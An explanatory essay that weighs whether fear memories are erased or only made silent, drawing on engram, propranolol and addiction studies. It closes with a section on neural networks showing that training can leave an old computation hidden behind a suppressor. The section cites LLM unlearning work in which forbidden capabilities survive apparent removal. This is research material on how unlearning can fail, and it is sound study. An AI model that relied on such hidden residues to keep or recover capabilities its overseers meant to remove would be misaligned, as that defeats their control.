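Researchers can also bypass the cue by engineering mice in which neurons active during learning start making a light-sensitive channel. Later, light through an optical fibre makes those neurons fire again, even when the mouse is in a place it has never seen.

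In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used light to reactivate a fear memory that seemed to be lost. According to The Scientist, they trained mice to fear a cage and labelled the neurons active during training. Shortly afterwards, they gave the mice a drug that stops synapses from strengthening. The mice became amnesic, but they showed the fear again when light activated the labelled neurons. Tonegawa concluded that in this kind of amnesia the memory may still exist but be inaccessible.

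The drug was anisomycin, which Nader and colleagues had used in 2000 to remove the fear of a tone. Ryan's mice received it after training, whereas Nader's rats received it after a reminder, so the two kinds of amnesia may differ. Still, if light can bring such a memory back, that greatly weakens the usual argument that the memory is gone because the cells could not make the proteins to store it.

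Tonegawa's group called a memory in this state a silent engram, meaning that researchers can activate it directly but natural cues cannot. According to SciTechDaily, they later argued that the brain stores a memory in the pattern of connections between engram cells, which forms within minutes of the event. On this view, stronger synapses let an ordinary cue reach the memory but are not needed to store it. This would explain the results in Nabavi's rats well. LTD would have made the cue ineffective without changing which cells were connected, and LTP would have made the cue effective again.

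Amnesia is a failure of retrieval in both the integration and silent-engram accounts. In the integration account, retrieval fails because a cue is missing, whereas in the silent-engram account it can fail with all the cues present because the synapses are too weak to respond to them.

Silent memories do not occur only after drugs:

- *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* reports on mice that remembered an object after a day but had forgotten it after two weeks. By then, their engram cells had fewer and smaller dendritic spines. The forgetting was nonetheless reversible.
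- The review *Optogenetics* describes mice with an early form of Alzheimer's disease in which light on the engram cells retrieved a memory that the mice no longer showed. Inducing LTP at the inputs to those cells restored both the spines and the memory.
- Wally, Nomoto and colleagues, in *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, used light to retrieve a short-term memory after the mice could no longer recall it naturally. Retraining within three days produced a lasting memory, so the hidden trace also gave the mice a head start in relearning.

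In the first two cases, spines were lost but the memory was still recoverable. Someone who looked only at the spines and the behaviour could reasonably have concluded that the memory was gone.

These results call for caution partly because the experiments stimulated the hippocampus, which represents places and events, while the case for erasing a cued fear concerns the amygdala. Stimulating hippocampal cells with light may bring back fear because their pathway to the amygdala is intact. That would not show whether a weakened link within the amygdala between a tone and a shock had survived.

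### When light fails too

Recent experiments by Bong-Kiun Kaang's laboratory in South Korea found conditions in which light does not bring a memory back. This finding is valuable because if light always brought memories back, it could not help to identify a missing one.

The laboratory studied the connections from the ventral hippocampus to the basal amygdala in mice that had learned to fear a chamber. Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* describes the results, which appeared in January 2026. After learning, the synapses between engram cells became more numerous, and their spines grew. Synapses between engram cells and other cells changed very little.

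A single dose of a drug that blocks protein synthesis, given straight after training, mostly prevented the spines from growing, but most of the new synapses still formed. These mice showed less fear in the chamber, but direct stimulation of the engram cells still produced fear. Repeated doses prevented both the growth and the new synapses, and stimulation then had much less effect.

Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026), in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, obtained a similar result by combining two drugs. They gave mice five shocks in a chamber, then injected them with salt water, anisomycin, or anisomycin with cycloheximide. They later returned the mice to the chamber, then put them in an unfamiliar one where light activated the connections from the engram cells.

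| Injection after training | Mice | Fear in the training chamber | Fear when light activated the engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 9 | Normal | Yes |
| Anisomycin | 8 | Reduced | Yes |
| Anisomycin and cycloheximide | 7 | Reduced further | No |

Both drug groups seemed to have forgotten when tested in the chamber, and only the light revealed that the group given anisomycin alone still had a usable trace. A plausible reading is that anisomycin left a silent engram, while the combination left none. Kim and colleagues did not examine the mechanism in this experiment, but they suggest synapse loss by analogy with the earlier work.

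The light may also have failed because the stronger drug treatment left fewer cells that could respond to it. Neurons in these mice became light-sensitive only if they made a particular protein around the time of learning, and the drugs block protein production. Researchers could check this by counting the light-sensitive cells in each group, or by labeling the cells first and giving the drugs much later.

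In both of Kaang's experiments, researchers gave the drug straight after training, so the memory may never have formed properly. A later treatment would also test reconsolidation more directly. To show that an established fear can be erased, researchers would have to let the new synapses form, confirm that activating the engram cells with light produces fear, and then eliminate that response.

### Young animals and the nets around neurons

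The most striking behavioural evidence that extinction can erase a fear comes from very young animals. According to The Scientist's *Brain proteins make fears last*, fear comes back after extinction in adult rats but not in rats less than three weeks old. In *Perineuronal Nets Protect Fear Memories from Erasure*, Gogolla, Caroni and colleagues (2009) looked for a change in the amygdala that could explain the difference.

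Perineuronal nets are dense meshes of proteins and sugars that form outside cells and wrap around certain neurons. Their main components are chondroitin sulphate proteoglycans, which are proteins with long sugar chains attached. When Gogolla and colleagues stained the amygdala of young mice, they saw far more of these nets as the animals passed the age at which extinction stops being permanent.

The timing could be a coincidence, since much else changes in a young brain over those weeks. Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in the amygdala of adult animals with chondroitinase ABC, an enzyme that breaks down the nets' sugar chains. Adults that learned a fear after this treatment could lose it permanently through extinction, as young animals do. This is good evidence that the nets cause at least part of the difference between young and adult animals.

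The nets seem to affect how the brain stores a fear in the first place, because dissolving them made only fears learned afterwards vulnerable. If they simply guarded a finished memory, dissolving them after learning should have exposed it. This result does not quite fit Yong's (2009) comparison, in *The guardians of fear*, of the nets to bodyguards for frightening memories. It also makes the enzyme a poor prospect for treating an old trauma, even apart from the difficulty of injecting it into a person's amygdala.

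As with the 10-minute extinction that Barad discussed, the only sign of erasure was that the fear did not return. This evidence is stronger here because one identified structure can control whether the fear returns, but the memory could still have become silent rather than been erased.

*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Mice learned to fear a chamber at 17 days old, an age from which they normally keep no lasting memory. The researchers labelled the hippocampal cells active during the training. When the mice were 63 days old, they froze in a different chamber when the researchers shone light on those cells. The light had no such effect on mice that had been in the first chamber at 17 days old without a shock, so the light was not frightening in itself. The researchers could also bring the memory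 back permanently.

These mice had forgotten their fear naturally rather than through extinction, so the experiment does not refute Gogolla and colleagues. But a fear learned in infancy can leave a trace for weeks after the animal stops showing any sign of it. The natural way to find out whether extinction in young animals erases anything would be to run the same kind of test with labelled amygdala cells, giving the light after extinction.

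### Losing half the synapses

In August 2026, news outlets reported that mice can lose more than half of the synapses in a memory centre of the brain and still remember what they have learned. They were covering *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (Lin, Tanaka and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

Mice do not hibernate naturally, but a group at the University of Tsukuba discovered in 2020 how to put them into a similar state by activating a circuit in the brain. The animals' metabolism and body temperature fall, and they recover afterwards. In *Putting mice into hibernation causes a major loss of synapses* (2026), Lin and colleagues kept mice in this state for 48 hours. Electrodes in the hippocampus showed that neurons fired about 70% less than usual. The researchers also used electron microscopes to count synapses in brain tissue taken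 before, during and after hibernation.

More than half of the hippocampal synapses disappeared, and large spines were as likely to be lost as small ones. This is surprising if large spines maintain memories. After the mice woke, many spines grew back at the same points on the neurons.

After hibernation, the mice could still distinguish the chamber they had been trained to fear from a neutral one and do a spatial task they had learned. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) reports that their recall was no worse than before and sometimes better. Neurons in the hippocampus that represent particular places also behaved much as they had before hibernation.

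Hibernation tended to spare synapses at multi-synaptic boutons, which are endings of one neuron that contact several spines at once. It also spared engram synapses that were clustered close together. Under anaesthesia, the clusters broke up, according to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*, so lower brain activity does not always protect them. The mice may have kept their memories because these connections survived, but Lin told GEN that the team had found a correlation and had not yet shown that the clusters cause a memory to last.

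Earlier work suggests that multi-synaptic boutons matter but does not settle what role the pattern of connections plays. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) found that neurons active during learning gained connections through these boutons but, unlike the engram cells in Kaang's experiments, showed no strong preference for connecting with one another. The two laboratories studied different pathways and used different methods, so both findings may be correct for the part of the brain each studied.

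The hibernation study makes lost synapses or shrunken spines much less convincing as evidence of erasure, because the mice lost more than half of these synaptic connections and still kept the memory. Fewer receptors in the amygdala after retrieval-extinction, or smaller spines after a drug, are therefore not enough to show that a fear is gone.

The study does not show that synapses are unimportant, though. Researchers cannot test a mouse's memory of a chamber while it hibernates, and many of the spines had returned by the time they could. The loss was also widespread, whereas a treatment for fear would need to affect the few synapses that carry one association. If a small cluster of synapses does hold a memory, removing only those might erase it while hardly changing the total number of synapses.

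The age of the memory may matter too. A 2026 preprint, *Hypometabolism induces silent memory engrams via hyperpolarization-disrupted replay-mediated consolidation*, argues that low metabolism can itself leave an engram silent by disrupting consolidation. If so, a drop in metabolism could make a recent memory inaccessible without affecting access to an older one.

### Do the original cells help to reduce the fear?

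A fear could also disappear because the cells that held it come to represent safety. The evidence comes from old memories, which are usually the hardest to change. Guo and colleagues report that extinction removed a fear in mice one day after training but not 30 days after.

Khalaf, Resch and colleagues (2018), in *Reactivation of recall-induced neurons contributes to remote fear memory attenuation*, studied mice with a month-old fear. They labelled neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that became active when the mice recalled the fear. Many of the same neurons were active again when the mice later lost their fear. The researchers also gave these neurons an artificial receptor so that a drug could control their activity. Treatment to reduce the fear worked properly only if the neurons could stay active during it. The treatment worked better when the researchers made the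 neurons more excitable, as Papageorgiou and Sanctuary report.

Quieting the cells involved in recall impaired extinction. If extinction depended only on a separate group of safety cells, this should have done no harm and might even have helped. Khalaf and colleagues concluded that the original fear trace is actively involved in its own weakening, which supports the idea that safe experience rewrites it.

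The result could also occur without the original memory being rewritten. A mouse may need to retrieve the old fear to learn that it no longer applies, even if the brain stores the new learning elsewhere. Quieting the cells would then interfere with learning much as hiding the cue would. Khalaf and colleagues also labelled the cells at recall, a month after training, so some may not have belonged to the original engram.

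To test whether the trace itself had changed, researchers could label cells during the original training and stimulate them with light before and after treatment. If stimulation caused fear before treatment but not after, and the cells still responded to light and still represented the training chamber, the most natural explanation would be that the treatment had rewritten the trace. If stimulation still caused fear, the treatment had left the old association usable.

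### Telling a missing trace from a silent one

Stimulation gives the clearest answer when it succeeds. If activating the original cells produces the old fear, and similar activation does not produce fear in animals that were never shocked, the trace still exists. A failure to produce fear is much weaker evidence that the trace is gone. To make a good case that a memory had gone, researchers would need several kinds of evidence besides the usual tests of behaviour.

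| Observation after treatment | Missing trace | Silent trace | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on the cells active during learning | No fear, although the same light produced it before treatment | Fear | Too few light-sensitive cells, or a fibre in the wrong place |
| LTP at the synapses that carry the cue | No more fear than in untrained animals | The cue produces fear again | An intact but suppressed memory may also fail to return |
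| Synapses between engram cells | The connections that learning added are gone | Many remain, but they are weak or small | A count may include mostly irrelevant synapses |

Whether a test can show that the trace is gone depends on which cells it examines. When a tone predicts a shock, the test has to include the amygdala, because a surviving memory of the training chamber in the hippocampus could produce freezing by itself. Researchers should also repeat the tests after some weeks, because missing connections may return. In the hibernating mice, many lost spines grew back in their old places.

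Researchers could test rats treated with retrieval-extinction the way Nabavi's rats were tested, by inducing LTP. If the procedure weakens the original synapses, as Clem and Huganir's results suggest, LTP should restore the fear, which would mean the memory was only silent. If LTP does not restore the fear but a change of chamber does, the treatment had suppressed an intact memory. Erasure would become the best explanation only if the fear did not return after LTP, a change of chamber, unsignalled shocks or direct stimulation of amygdala cells that had produced it before the treatment.

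## Whether patients keep the benefit

Nobody can label the cells that hold a patient's phobia, but doctors can prescribe propranolol, a beta-blocker widely used for about 50 years. Researchers think it interferes indirectly with the protein synthesis that an unstable memory needs. If so, a pill taken around the time of a reminder might stop a fear from being stored again.

### Less startle, but the same expectations

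The human work began with *Beyond extinction* (Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet, 2009). Volunteers saw two pictures of spiders, one of which was paired with a shock. The next day, 20 people took 40 milligrams of propranolol and then saw the shock-paired picture once. Another 20 took a placebo before the same reminder, and 20 took propranolol without a reminder. On the third day, everyone went through extinction training, received a few unsignalled shocks and took a final test.

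The experiment used startle to measure fear. On the third day, the placebo group and the group without a reminder still startled more at the shock-paired picture, and the unsignalled shocks brought their fear back after extinction. People who had both the drug and the reminder did not startle more at that picture than at the other one, even after the shocks, but they expected a shock as much as the placebo group did.

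Kindt and colleagues suggest that the drug disrupted an emotional memory in the amygdala but left the factual memory in the hippocampus intact. If so, at most the emotional part of the association was gone, because people could still say what they expected to happen. Kindt and colleagues also acknowledged that no behavioural test could show whether the emotional part had been erased or just could not be retrieved.

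The surviving knowledge could matter to a patient. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, point out that people can come to fear a cue just from being told that a shock will follow it. So it is a little surprising that these volunteers expected a shock without startling more. It is unclear how long the startle response would stay low in a patient who kept expecting harm.

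The result also does not fit well with research on retrieval-extinction. According to *Dissociating response systems*, skin conductance mainly reflects what people know about the shock, while startle is a more specific measure of fear. Propranolol reduced startle, whereas retrieval-extinction had reduced fear in people only as measured by skin conductance. If both treatments change the same unstable memory, they should affect the same measures.

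### Attempts to repeat the result

Some later experiments with propranolol succeeded. *Pharmacologically induced amnesia for learned fear is time and sleep dependent* compared propranolol with nadolol, a beta-blocker that barely enters the brain. The two drugs had similar effects on blood pressure and heart rate, but only propranolol reduced startle a week later, so those effects alone cannot explain the result. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* describes three experiments with 127 volunteers. When the reminder was the shock itself, propranolol weakened the fear of every cue linked with the shock for at least two weeks, which would be useful for a trauma with many triggers.

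Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, tried the procedure again with 44 people but failed to reduce their fear. *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* also found that propranolol did not reduce fear of a cue people had been reminded of. People given the drug responded less to that cue than to one they had not been reminded of, but comparison with the placebo group showed that the difference came from an unusually strong response to the second cue.

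Kindt's group also took part in the two failures already described, with 39 and 91 volunteers, so inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain them.

### Spiders, speeches and dentists

Laboratory fears are a day or two old when researchers try to change them, whereas a phobia may have lasted for decades. Soeter and Kindt reported the most dramatic result with a real fear in 2015. Their participants were afraid of spiders, though not severely enough for a diagnosis. One group spent about two minutes close to a tarantula, expecting to have to pick it up, and then took propranolol. Afterwards they approached spiders they had previously avoided. They did not report less fear until three months later, but both changes lasted a year. People who took a placebo, or who took propranolol without the encounter with the tarantula, did not improve.

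Walsh and colleagues calculated an average benefit of 0.71 standard deviations for drug treatments for phobias and trauma, but this one trial contributed a disproportionate share of it.

Other placebo-controlled trials have been less encouraging. In *Reconsolidation-based treatment for fear of public speaking*, 40 people took propranolol and 20 took a placebo after giving a speech. The researchers varied the speech from zero to nine minutes, presumably because nobody knew how long the reminder should be. Fear fell substantially, but propranolol did not reliably do better than placebo. A small trial for fear of spiders had the same outcome. In *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety*, patients who took the drug around the time of a dental procedure did not differ significantly in anxiety from those who took a placebo.

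Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025), in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, tested 69 people with diagnosed spider phobia and followed them for a year. For the reminder, participants put their hands on a glass box in front of an open terrarium while the experimenter sprayed a tarantula with water to make it move. They then took propranolol or a placebo. The placebo group (25 people) and one propranolol group (22) had to approach spiders again two days later, and a second propranolol group (22) had to do so four weeks later.

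Two days after treatment, there was hardly any evidence that propranolol worked better than placebo. Both groups reported much less fear after meeting the spiders, and their reports did not differ over the first three months. A difference appeared only over the full year. The propranolol group that met spiders after two days approached the tarantula more closely than the placebo group did, and the data were about 35 times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. That propranolol group's self-reported fear also followed a better course from the fourth week onwards. The propranolol group that waited four weeks did no better than the placebo group.

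This last result is hard to reconcile with a single-session cure, because a four-week wait should not have mattered if the pill had removed the fear. Peters and colleagues think that people need to encounter a spider soon after treatment, discover that they can cope, and stop thinking of themselves as phobic. That is plausible, but it would mean that much of the lasting benefit comes from new learning. The trial also had no placebo group that waited four weeks, so it cannot show whether the delay weakened an effect of the drug or only postponed helpful exposure.

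There are other reasons for caution. Before treatment, the researchers did not measure how closely people would approach a tarantula, and only 51 of the 69 returned for the final test. Heart rate and blood pressure fell no further after propranolol than after placebo, so there is no direct sign that the drug took effect. The placebo group's large improvement may have come from the reminder itself, which was more demanding than the one in 2015 and may have worked as exposure therapy.

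### Post-traumatic stress disorder

*Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome* describes how therapists now use propranolol for trauma. The patient writes one or two pages about the event, in the first person and the present tense, including at least five bodily sensations. About 75 minutes after taking the drug, the patient reads the account aloud. The patient attends six weekly sessions of 10 to 25 minutes each.

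*Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD* describes the first placebo-controlled trial, a much simpler one by Brunet and colleagues in 2008. Nineteen patients with chronic post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) recalled their trauma in one session, after which 9 took propranolol and 10 took a placebo. When they later imagined the event, the propranolol group had weaker skin conductance and heart rate responses. However, Schroyens and colleagues note that the drug had no significant effect on PTSD symptoms.

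In 2018, Brunet and colleagues reported a clinically significant benefit from propranolol in a randomised trial cited in *Paris MEM*, the plan for a large trial after the terrorist attacks of 2015–16 in France. Every patient recalled the trauma, with either propranolol or a placebo, so the comparison could show whether the drug added to the effect of recall alone. Other trials have had less consistent results. Among those that tried to block reconsolidation, mainly in people with phobias or PTSD, Schroyens and colleagues give two examples with clear benefits, four with mixed results and six with no effect, including a 2015 PTSD trial by Wood and colleagues.

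*Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing* pooled randomised trials of drugs and psychological methods and found a large average benefit. The only psychological treatment of this type in the analysis, RTM, had a large effect, but its trials were at high risk of bias, mostly because of how they recruited veterans and because their control groups were too small. The reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low, and they declined to say whether any of these treatments works through reconsolidation.

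Studies without a placebo have produced some of the most impressive figures:

- In three open-label trials in France, Canada and the United States, where patients knew they were taking propranolol, symptoms fell and were still lower six months later.
- *Tackling the global problem of traumatic stress in low-income countries* compared six weeks of propranolol sessions with 26 weeks of paroxetine, an antidepressant, in Nepal. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* reports that both groups improved and that nobody scored above the cutoff for PTSD at 26 weeks. Only 34 people, 74% of those enrolled, completed the study as planned.
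- In a series of cases by Kindt and van Emmerik, propranolol helped patients whose expectations the session had violated, but not the others.

These results are good news for the patients, but they provide little evidence about the drug's effect. Reading a detailed account of a trauma aloud six times is a form of exposure therapy, which often helps by itself. The improvement on placebo in the spider trial shows how much a brief encounter and a patient's hope can help.

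### Craving and relapse

In animals, retrieval-extinction had a larger average benefit for appetitive memories than for fear memories, so addiction is a natural condition to try it on. In *A Memory Retrieval-Extinction Procedure to Prevent Drug Craving and Relapse*, Xue, Luo and colleagues (2012) tested it on people in hospital who had stopped using heroin. On two consecutive days, two groups watched a five-minute video about heroin and then had an hour of extinction with heroin-related cues, one group after ten minutes and the other after six hours. A third group watched a neutral video before extinction. The table compares this trial with two later ones.

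| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Last test | Result of a reminder shortly before extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 66 people dependent on heroin | Neutral video, or a six-hour gap | 180 days | Less craving after a heroin video |
| Germeroth and colleagues | 88 smokers | Reminder unrelated to smoking | 1 month | Less craving, and 2.4 fewer cigarettes a day |
| Li and colleagues | 46 people, nearly all methamphetamine users | Reminder alone, or reminder and Tetris | About 1 month | Less craving than after the reminder alone |

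The effect lasted six months, which is long for a laboratory effect, and these were old memories that people had strengthened with every dose. But the heroin trial measured craving after a video, and *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation* notes that this does not establish that the procedure prevents relapse. By the last test, each group had shrunk from 22 people to between 16 and 18.

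Xue and colleagues were also cautious about how the procedure worked. In rats that had learned to prefer places linked with drugs, it completely prevented the preference from returning after a new dose. In rats that had learned to obtain the drug themselves, it only reduced drug seeking. The procedure also amplified molecular changes that ordinary extinction produces in the amygdala and in a prefrontal region that supports extinction memories, so it may have both weakened the drug memory and strengthened extinction.

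*Effect of a Brief Memory Updating Intervention on Smoking Behavior* (Germeroth, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) measured outcomes closer to what matters to patients. The reminder group smoked less, but the groups did not differ significantly in days of abstinence, relapse or urine levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. A registered trial of the same kind of training, *Behavioral Memory Modulation in Nicotine Addiction*, has 191 participants and should produce a more precise result.

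Struik, De Vries and Peters (2019), in *Detrimental Effects of a Retrieval-Extinction Procedure on Nicotine Seeking*, found that rats given a reminder before each extinction session kept seeking nicotine for longer than rats given extinction alone. *Targeting the Reconsolidation of Licit Drug Memories to Prevent Relapse* notes that the difference persisted in a test of spontaneous recovery.

Trials from 2025 do little to settle whether patients keep the benefit. *Exploring Post‐Retrieval Strategies to Reduce Drug Craving in Methamphetamine Use Disorders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) had no group that received extinction without a reminder, so ordinary extinction could explain the benefit. In that paper, "relapse" means a renewed response to drug cues. In *The neural signature of methylphenidate-enhanced memory disruption in human drug addiction*, Ceceli, King and colleagues (2025) gave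 18 people with cocaine addiction either a placebo or methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders, before a reminder and extinction. They saw differences in brain activity, but the memory was a link between cartoons and a drug video, which participants had learned roughly five hours earlier. An old memory of real drug use might respond differently.

The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from a ketamine trial by Das and colleagues in people with drinking problems, described in *Treating addiction with an addictive drug*. One infusion after a reminder of alcohol reduced how often they drank, compared with the reminder alone or ketamine alone, for up to nine months. This difference makes the result harder to attribute to a general effect of ketamine.

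### Why a trial cannot settle the question of erasure

Even if propranolol and a reminder kept people with spider phobia well for ten years, the old memory could still be intact. Someone who handles a spider successfully in the first week will probably avoid spiders less afterwards, and every harmless encounter at home or on holiday adds extinction in a new place, which is known to reduce renewal. A small early advantage could therefore grow. Even if the benefit depended on the reminder and its timing, that would not show whether the memory was lost or the patient could no longer retrieve it.

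A trial that found no benefit would not refute reconsolidation. The reminder may have failed to destabilise the memory, which nobody can yet check in a patient. The dose may have been too low, or the placebo group may have improved so much that the drug had little room to help.

The fear may also not depend on a single memory of a bad event. Carpenter and colleagues cite research in which 18% to 57.5% of people with a specific phobia could recall an event that had caused it. Others may have learned the fear by watching a frightened parent or hearing warnings, and most fears spread to many related situations over the years. A drug could completely block the reconsolidation of one memory and leave the patient almost as afraid as before.

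## What overwriting would require in a neural network

In an artificial neural network, unlike in a patient's brain, researchers can read every connection, switch parts off, and retrain from a saved copy. This makes it easier to study when training removes an old computation and when it only adds something that hides it.

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers between simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection multiplies the number that passes through it by a weight. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review, explains that networks store what they have learned in these weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. The usual method is gradient descent. The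 computer calculates how a tiny increase in each weight would change the loss (the gradient), moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

### When a weight gets no correction

*Position* (2025) writes out the gradient for a network with two layers of weights. With a single unit in each layer, it is

gradient for the first weight = input × second weight × error

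where the error is the actual output minus the desired one. If any of the three terms is zero, the first weight does not change.

The input is zero when nothing in the training data sets the computation off. A weight that matters only for French sentences gets no correction from English ones. The error is zero when the output is already right, even if it is right only because one part of the network cancels another. And if the second weight is zero, the error cannot get back to the first. (Some trainers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and does not depend on the error.)

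Cancellation can also begin during training, before the old computation has changed much. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a similar effect in ordinary learning. A network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the horizontal position alone was just enough to separate them, the network learned to use it and ignored the vertical position, even with longer training. Once the network was getting the right answers from the horizontal position, too little error remained for it to learn to use the vertical one. In the same way, a suppressor that grows quickly could remove the error that would otherwise have weakened the old computation.

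### A pathway and its suppressor

A constructed example shows how much of an old computation can survive. It is the simplest case that has both a pathway and a suppressor, and the numbers do not come from any experiment. Let the output be

y = uv − c

where u and v are the two weights of an old pathway and c is a suppressor. At the start, u = v = 2 and c = 0, so the old response is 4. The trainer wants no response and therefore minimises ½y². With continuous gradient descent, in which the steps are infinitely small, the weights change at these rates:

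du/dt = −yv

dv/dt = −yu

dc/dt = ky

The constant k is the learning rate of c relative to that of u and v. The rates of change of c, u and v all have y as a factor, so learning stops when y reaches zero, even if uv is still large.

*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) points out that u² − v² stays constant in a pathway of this kind. Since u and v start equal, they remain equal, and the first equation becomes du/dt = −yu. Dividing it by the third gives du/dc = −u/k, so u = 2e^(−c/k) and

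uv = 4e^(−2c/k)

Training ends when uv = c, which means c = 4e^(−2c/k). With equal learning rates (k = 1), both end at about 0.80, which leaves the old pathway at 20% of its original strength. If c learns ten times faster (k = 10), both end at about 2.45, and the old pathway keeps 61% of its original strength.

Now suppose the trainer holds c at zero. The output is then just uv, which changes at the rate −2(uv)². Solving this gives

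uv = 4/(1 + 8t)

The pathway's strength approaches zero but never reaches it, because the correction to each weight depends on the other weight and on the output, and both weights and the output are shrinking.

| Treatment of c | uv after training | Output after training | Output once c is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns as fast as u and v | 0.80 (20%) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Learns ten times faster | 2.45 (61%) | 0 | 2.45 |
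| Held at zero until t = 10 | 0.05 (1%) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The third network ranks last if we look only at the output after training, because it still responds slightly. Removing c reverses the ranking, because part of the old response then returns in the first two networks without retraining, much as an extinguished fear returns in a new room.

More training would not help the first two networks, since their error is zero. Freezing c at its final value would not help either, because c would still cancel the pathway. The trainer has to remove c's effect. Each time c is reset to zero and allowed to learn again, training corrects some of what is left of the pathway. A second round of training reduces uv from 0.80 to about 0.38, and a third to about 0.24.

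### What the example leaves out

The percentage of the old pathway that survives depends on how the suppressor is built. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives the equations for two pathways, each with two weights, that share one error. Suppose the first pathway has strength uv, starting at 4, and the second is a suppressor that opposes it with strength s and has two weights of equal size. Training then strengthens the second pathway by the same factor as it weakens the first, so uv × s stays constant. If s starts at 0.01, both pathways end at 0.2, and 5% of the old one survives. If s starts at 1, both end at 2, and half of the old one survives. A network that already has a strong suppressor may therefore keep more of the old association.

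Part of the old pathway can survive even when the suppressor is held at zero. Suppose u starts at 3 and v at 4/3, so that the response is again 4. Because u² − v² stays constant, v falls to zero while u falls only to about 2.69. The response is then gone without being suppressed, but the first half of the pathway is almost intact. If the network were retrained to give the old response, the response would initially return more than 70 times as fast as in the third network in the table.

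*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) makes the same point with another two-weight pathway. The pathway's output can be zero while the gradient for learning the forbidden response is still large. Reducing the activity inside the pathway, as well as its output, shrinks that gradient. A pathway with an intact first half resembles a silent engram in a mouse because the stored material remains but the usual cue no longer produces the response.

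### The same arithmetic in animal learning

In the Rescorla–Wagner model, extinction is pure unlearning only if the surroundings are left out. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) includes the room as a cue. During extinction, the tone's association with the shock weakens, while the room acquires a negative association and becomes a safety signal. When the two cancel, the animal no longer expects a shock, so there is no prediction error and learning stops. If the tone's association starts at 1, the room's starts at 0 and both change equally fast, half of the tone's association survives.

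On this account, treatments that keep the room from becoming a strong safety signal should produce more unlearning. Moving the animal to a new room removes the old safety signal and brings the error back, as resetting c does in the example. This could explain why extinction in several places reduces renewal. Giving shocks without the tone during extinction makes it harder for the room to become a safety signal, and this reduced renewal in rats. Presenting two extinguished cues together should also help, because the remaining fear of the two cues adds up to more than the room can cancel. This reduced spontaneous recovery in rats.

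The evidence from people fits the model less consistently. In *Protection from extinction in human fear conditioning*, Lovibond, Davis and O'Flaherty (2000) added a known safety signal while volunteers were losing their fear of another cue. As the model predicts, the fear returned when they met that cue alone, in both their skin conductance and their expectation of a shock. But in a second experiment, an added cue that predicted a shock also disrupted extinction, when it should have increased the error and deepened the unlearning. *Compound Stimulus Presentation Does Not Deepen Extinction in Human Causal Learning* likewise found no benefit from combining cues. Cancelled error can therefore explain some of the return of fear, but people also seem to learn about the particular combination of cues present.

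### A candidate condition

The constructed example suggests that training should weaken an old computation itself if the computation is active during training, its suppressor is disabled, and error reaches the weights that carry it. If the suppressor is free to grow, it may remove the error before the old computation weakens.

The first and last parts resemble retrieval and prediction error, which reconsolidation researchers usually require a reminder to produce. An extinction memory corresponds to the suppressor. When a reminder comes before any extinction, as in Monfils's rats, no extinction memory exists yet to interfere, but one can form once the safe trials begin.

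Osan, Tort and Amaral (2011), in *A Mismatch-Based Model for Memory Reconsolidation and Extinction in Attractor Networks*, built a version of this idea into a network of 100 simulated neurons. The network stores each memory as a pattern of activity, which it tends to complete when given a part. If a reminder retrieves the shock pattern but the current situation does not quite match it, the model weakens the connections responsible for the mismatch. If the situation differs too much, the network does not retrieve the shock pattern and instead stores a new safety pattern without weakening the old connections.

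In the simulations, one long exposure therefore left the shock memory largely intact, while several medium-length exposures weakened it. The model also reproduced the findings that anisomycin has opposite effects after medium and long exposures, and that the memory is protected from anisomycin when connections cannot weaken.

*Shifting from fear to safety through deconditioning-update* uses a similar network to simulate exposures that include a weak footshock. The weak shock makes the situation more like the original training, so in the first sessions the network keeps retrieving the old pattern and weakening it. Simulated fear fell faster with the weak shock than without it, and there was less renewal.

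### A network small enough to check

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested something close to the constructed example in a small trained network that compresses 16 numbers into 4 and then reconstructs the original 16. Each number gives the strength of one feature, and most are zero at any one time. The researchers trained the network to stop reconstructing feature B while still reconstructing the other 15.

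The researchers first allowed only the output part of the network to change. This part includes a bias for each output, a constant the network adds that can act much like −c. They scored how well B's output still distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score across 30 networks fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Restoring only B's old bias raised it to 0.82, so the network had kept most of the information even though B's output no longer responded.

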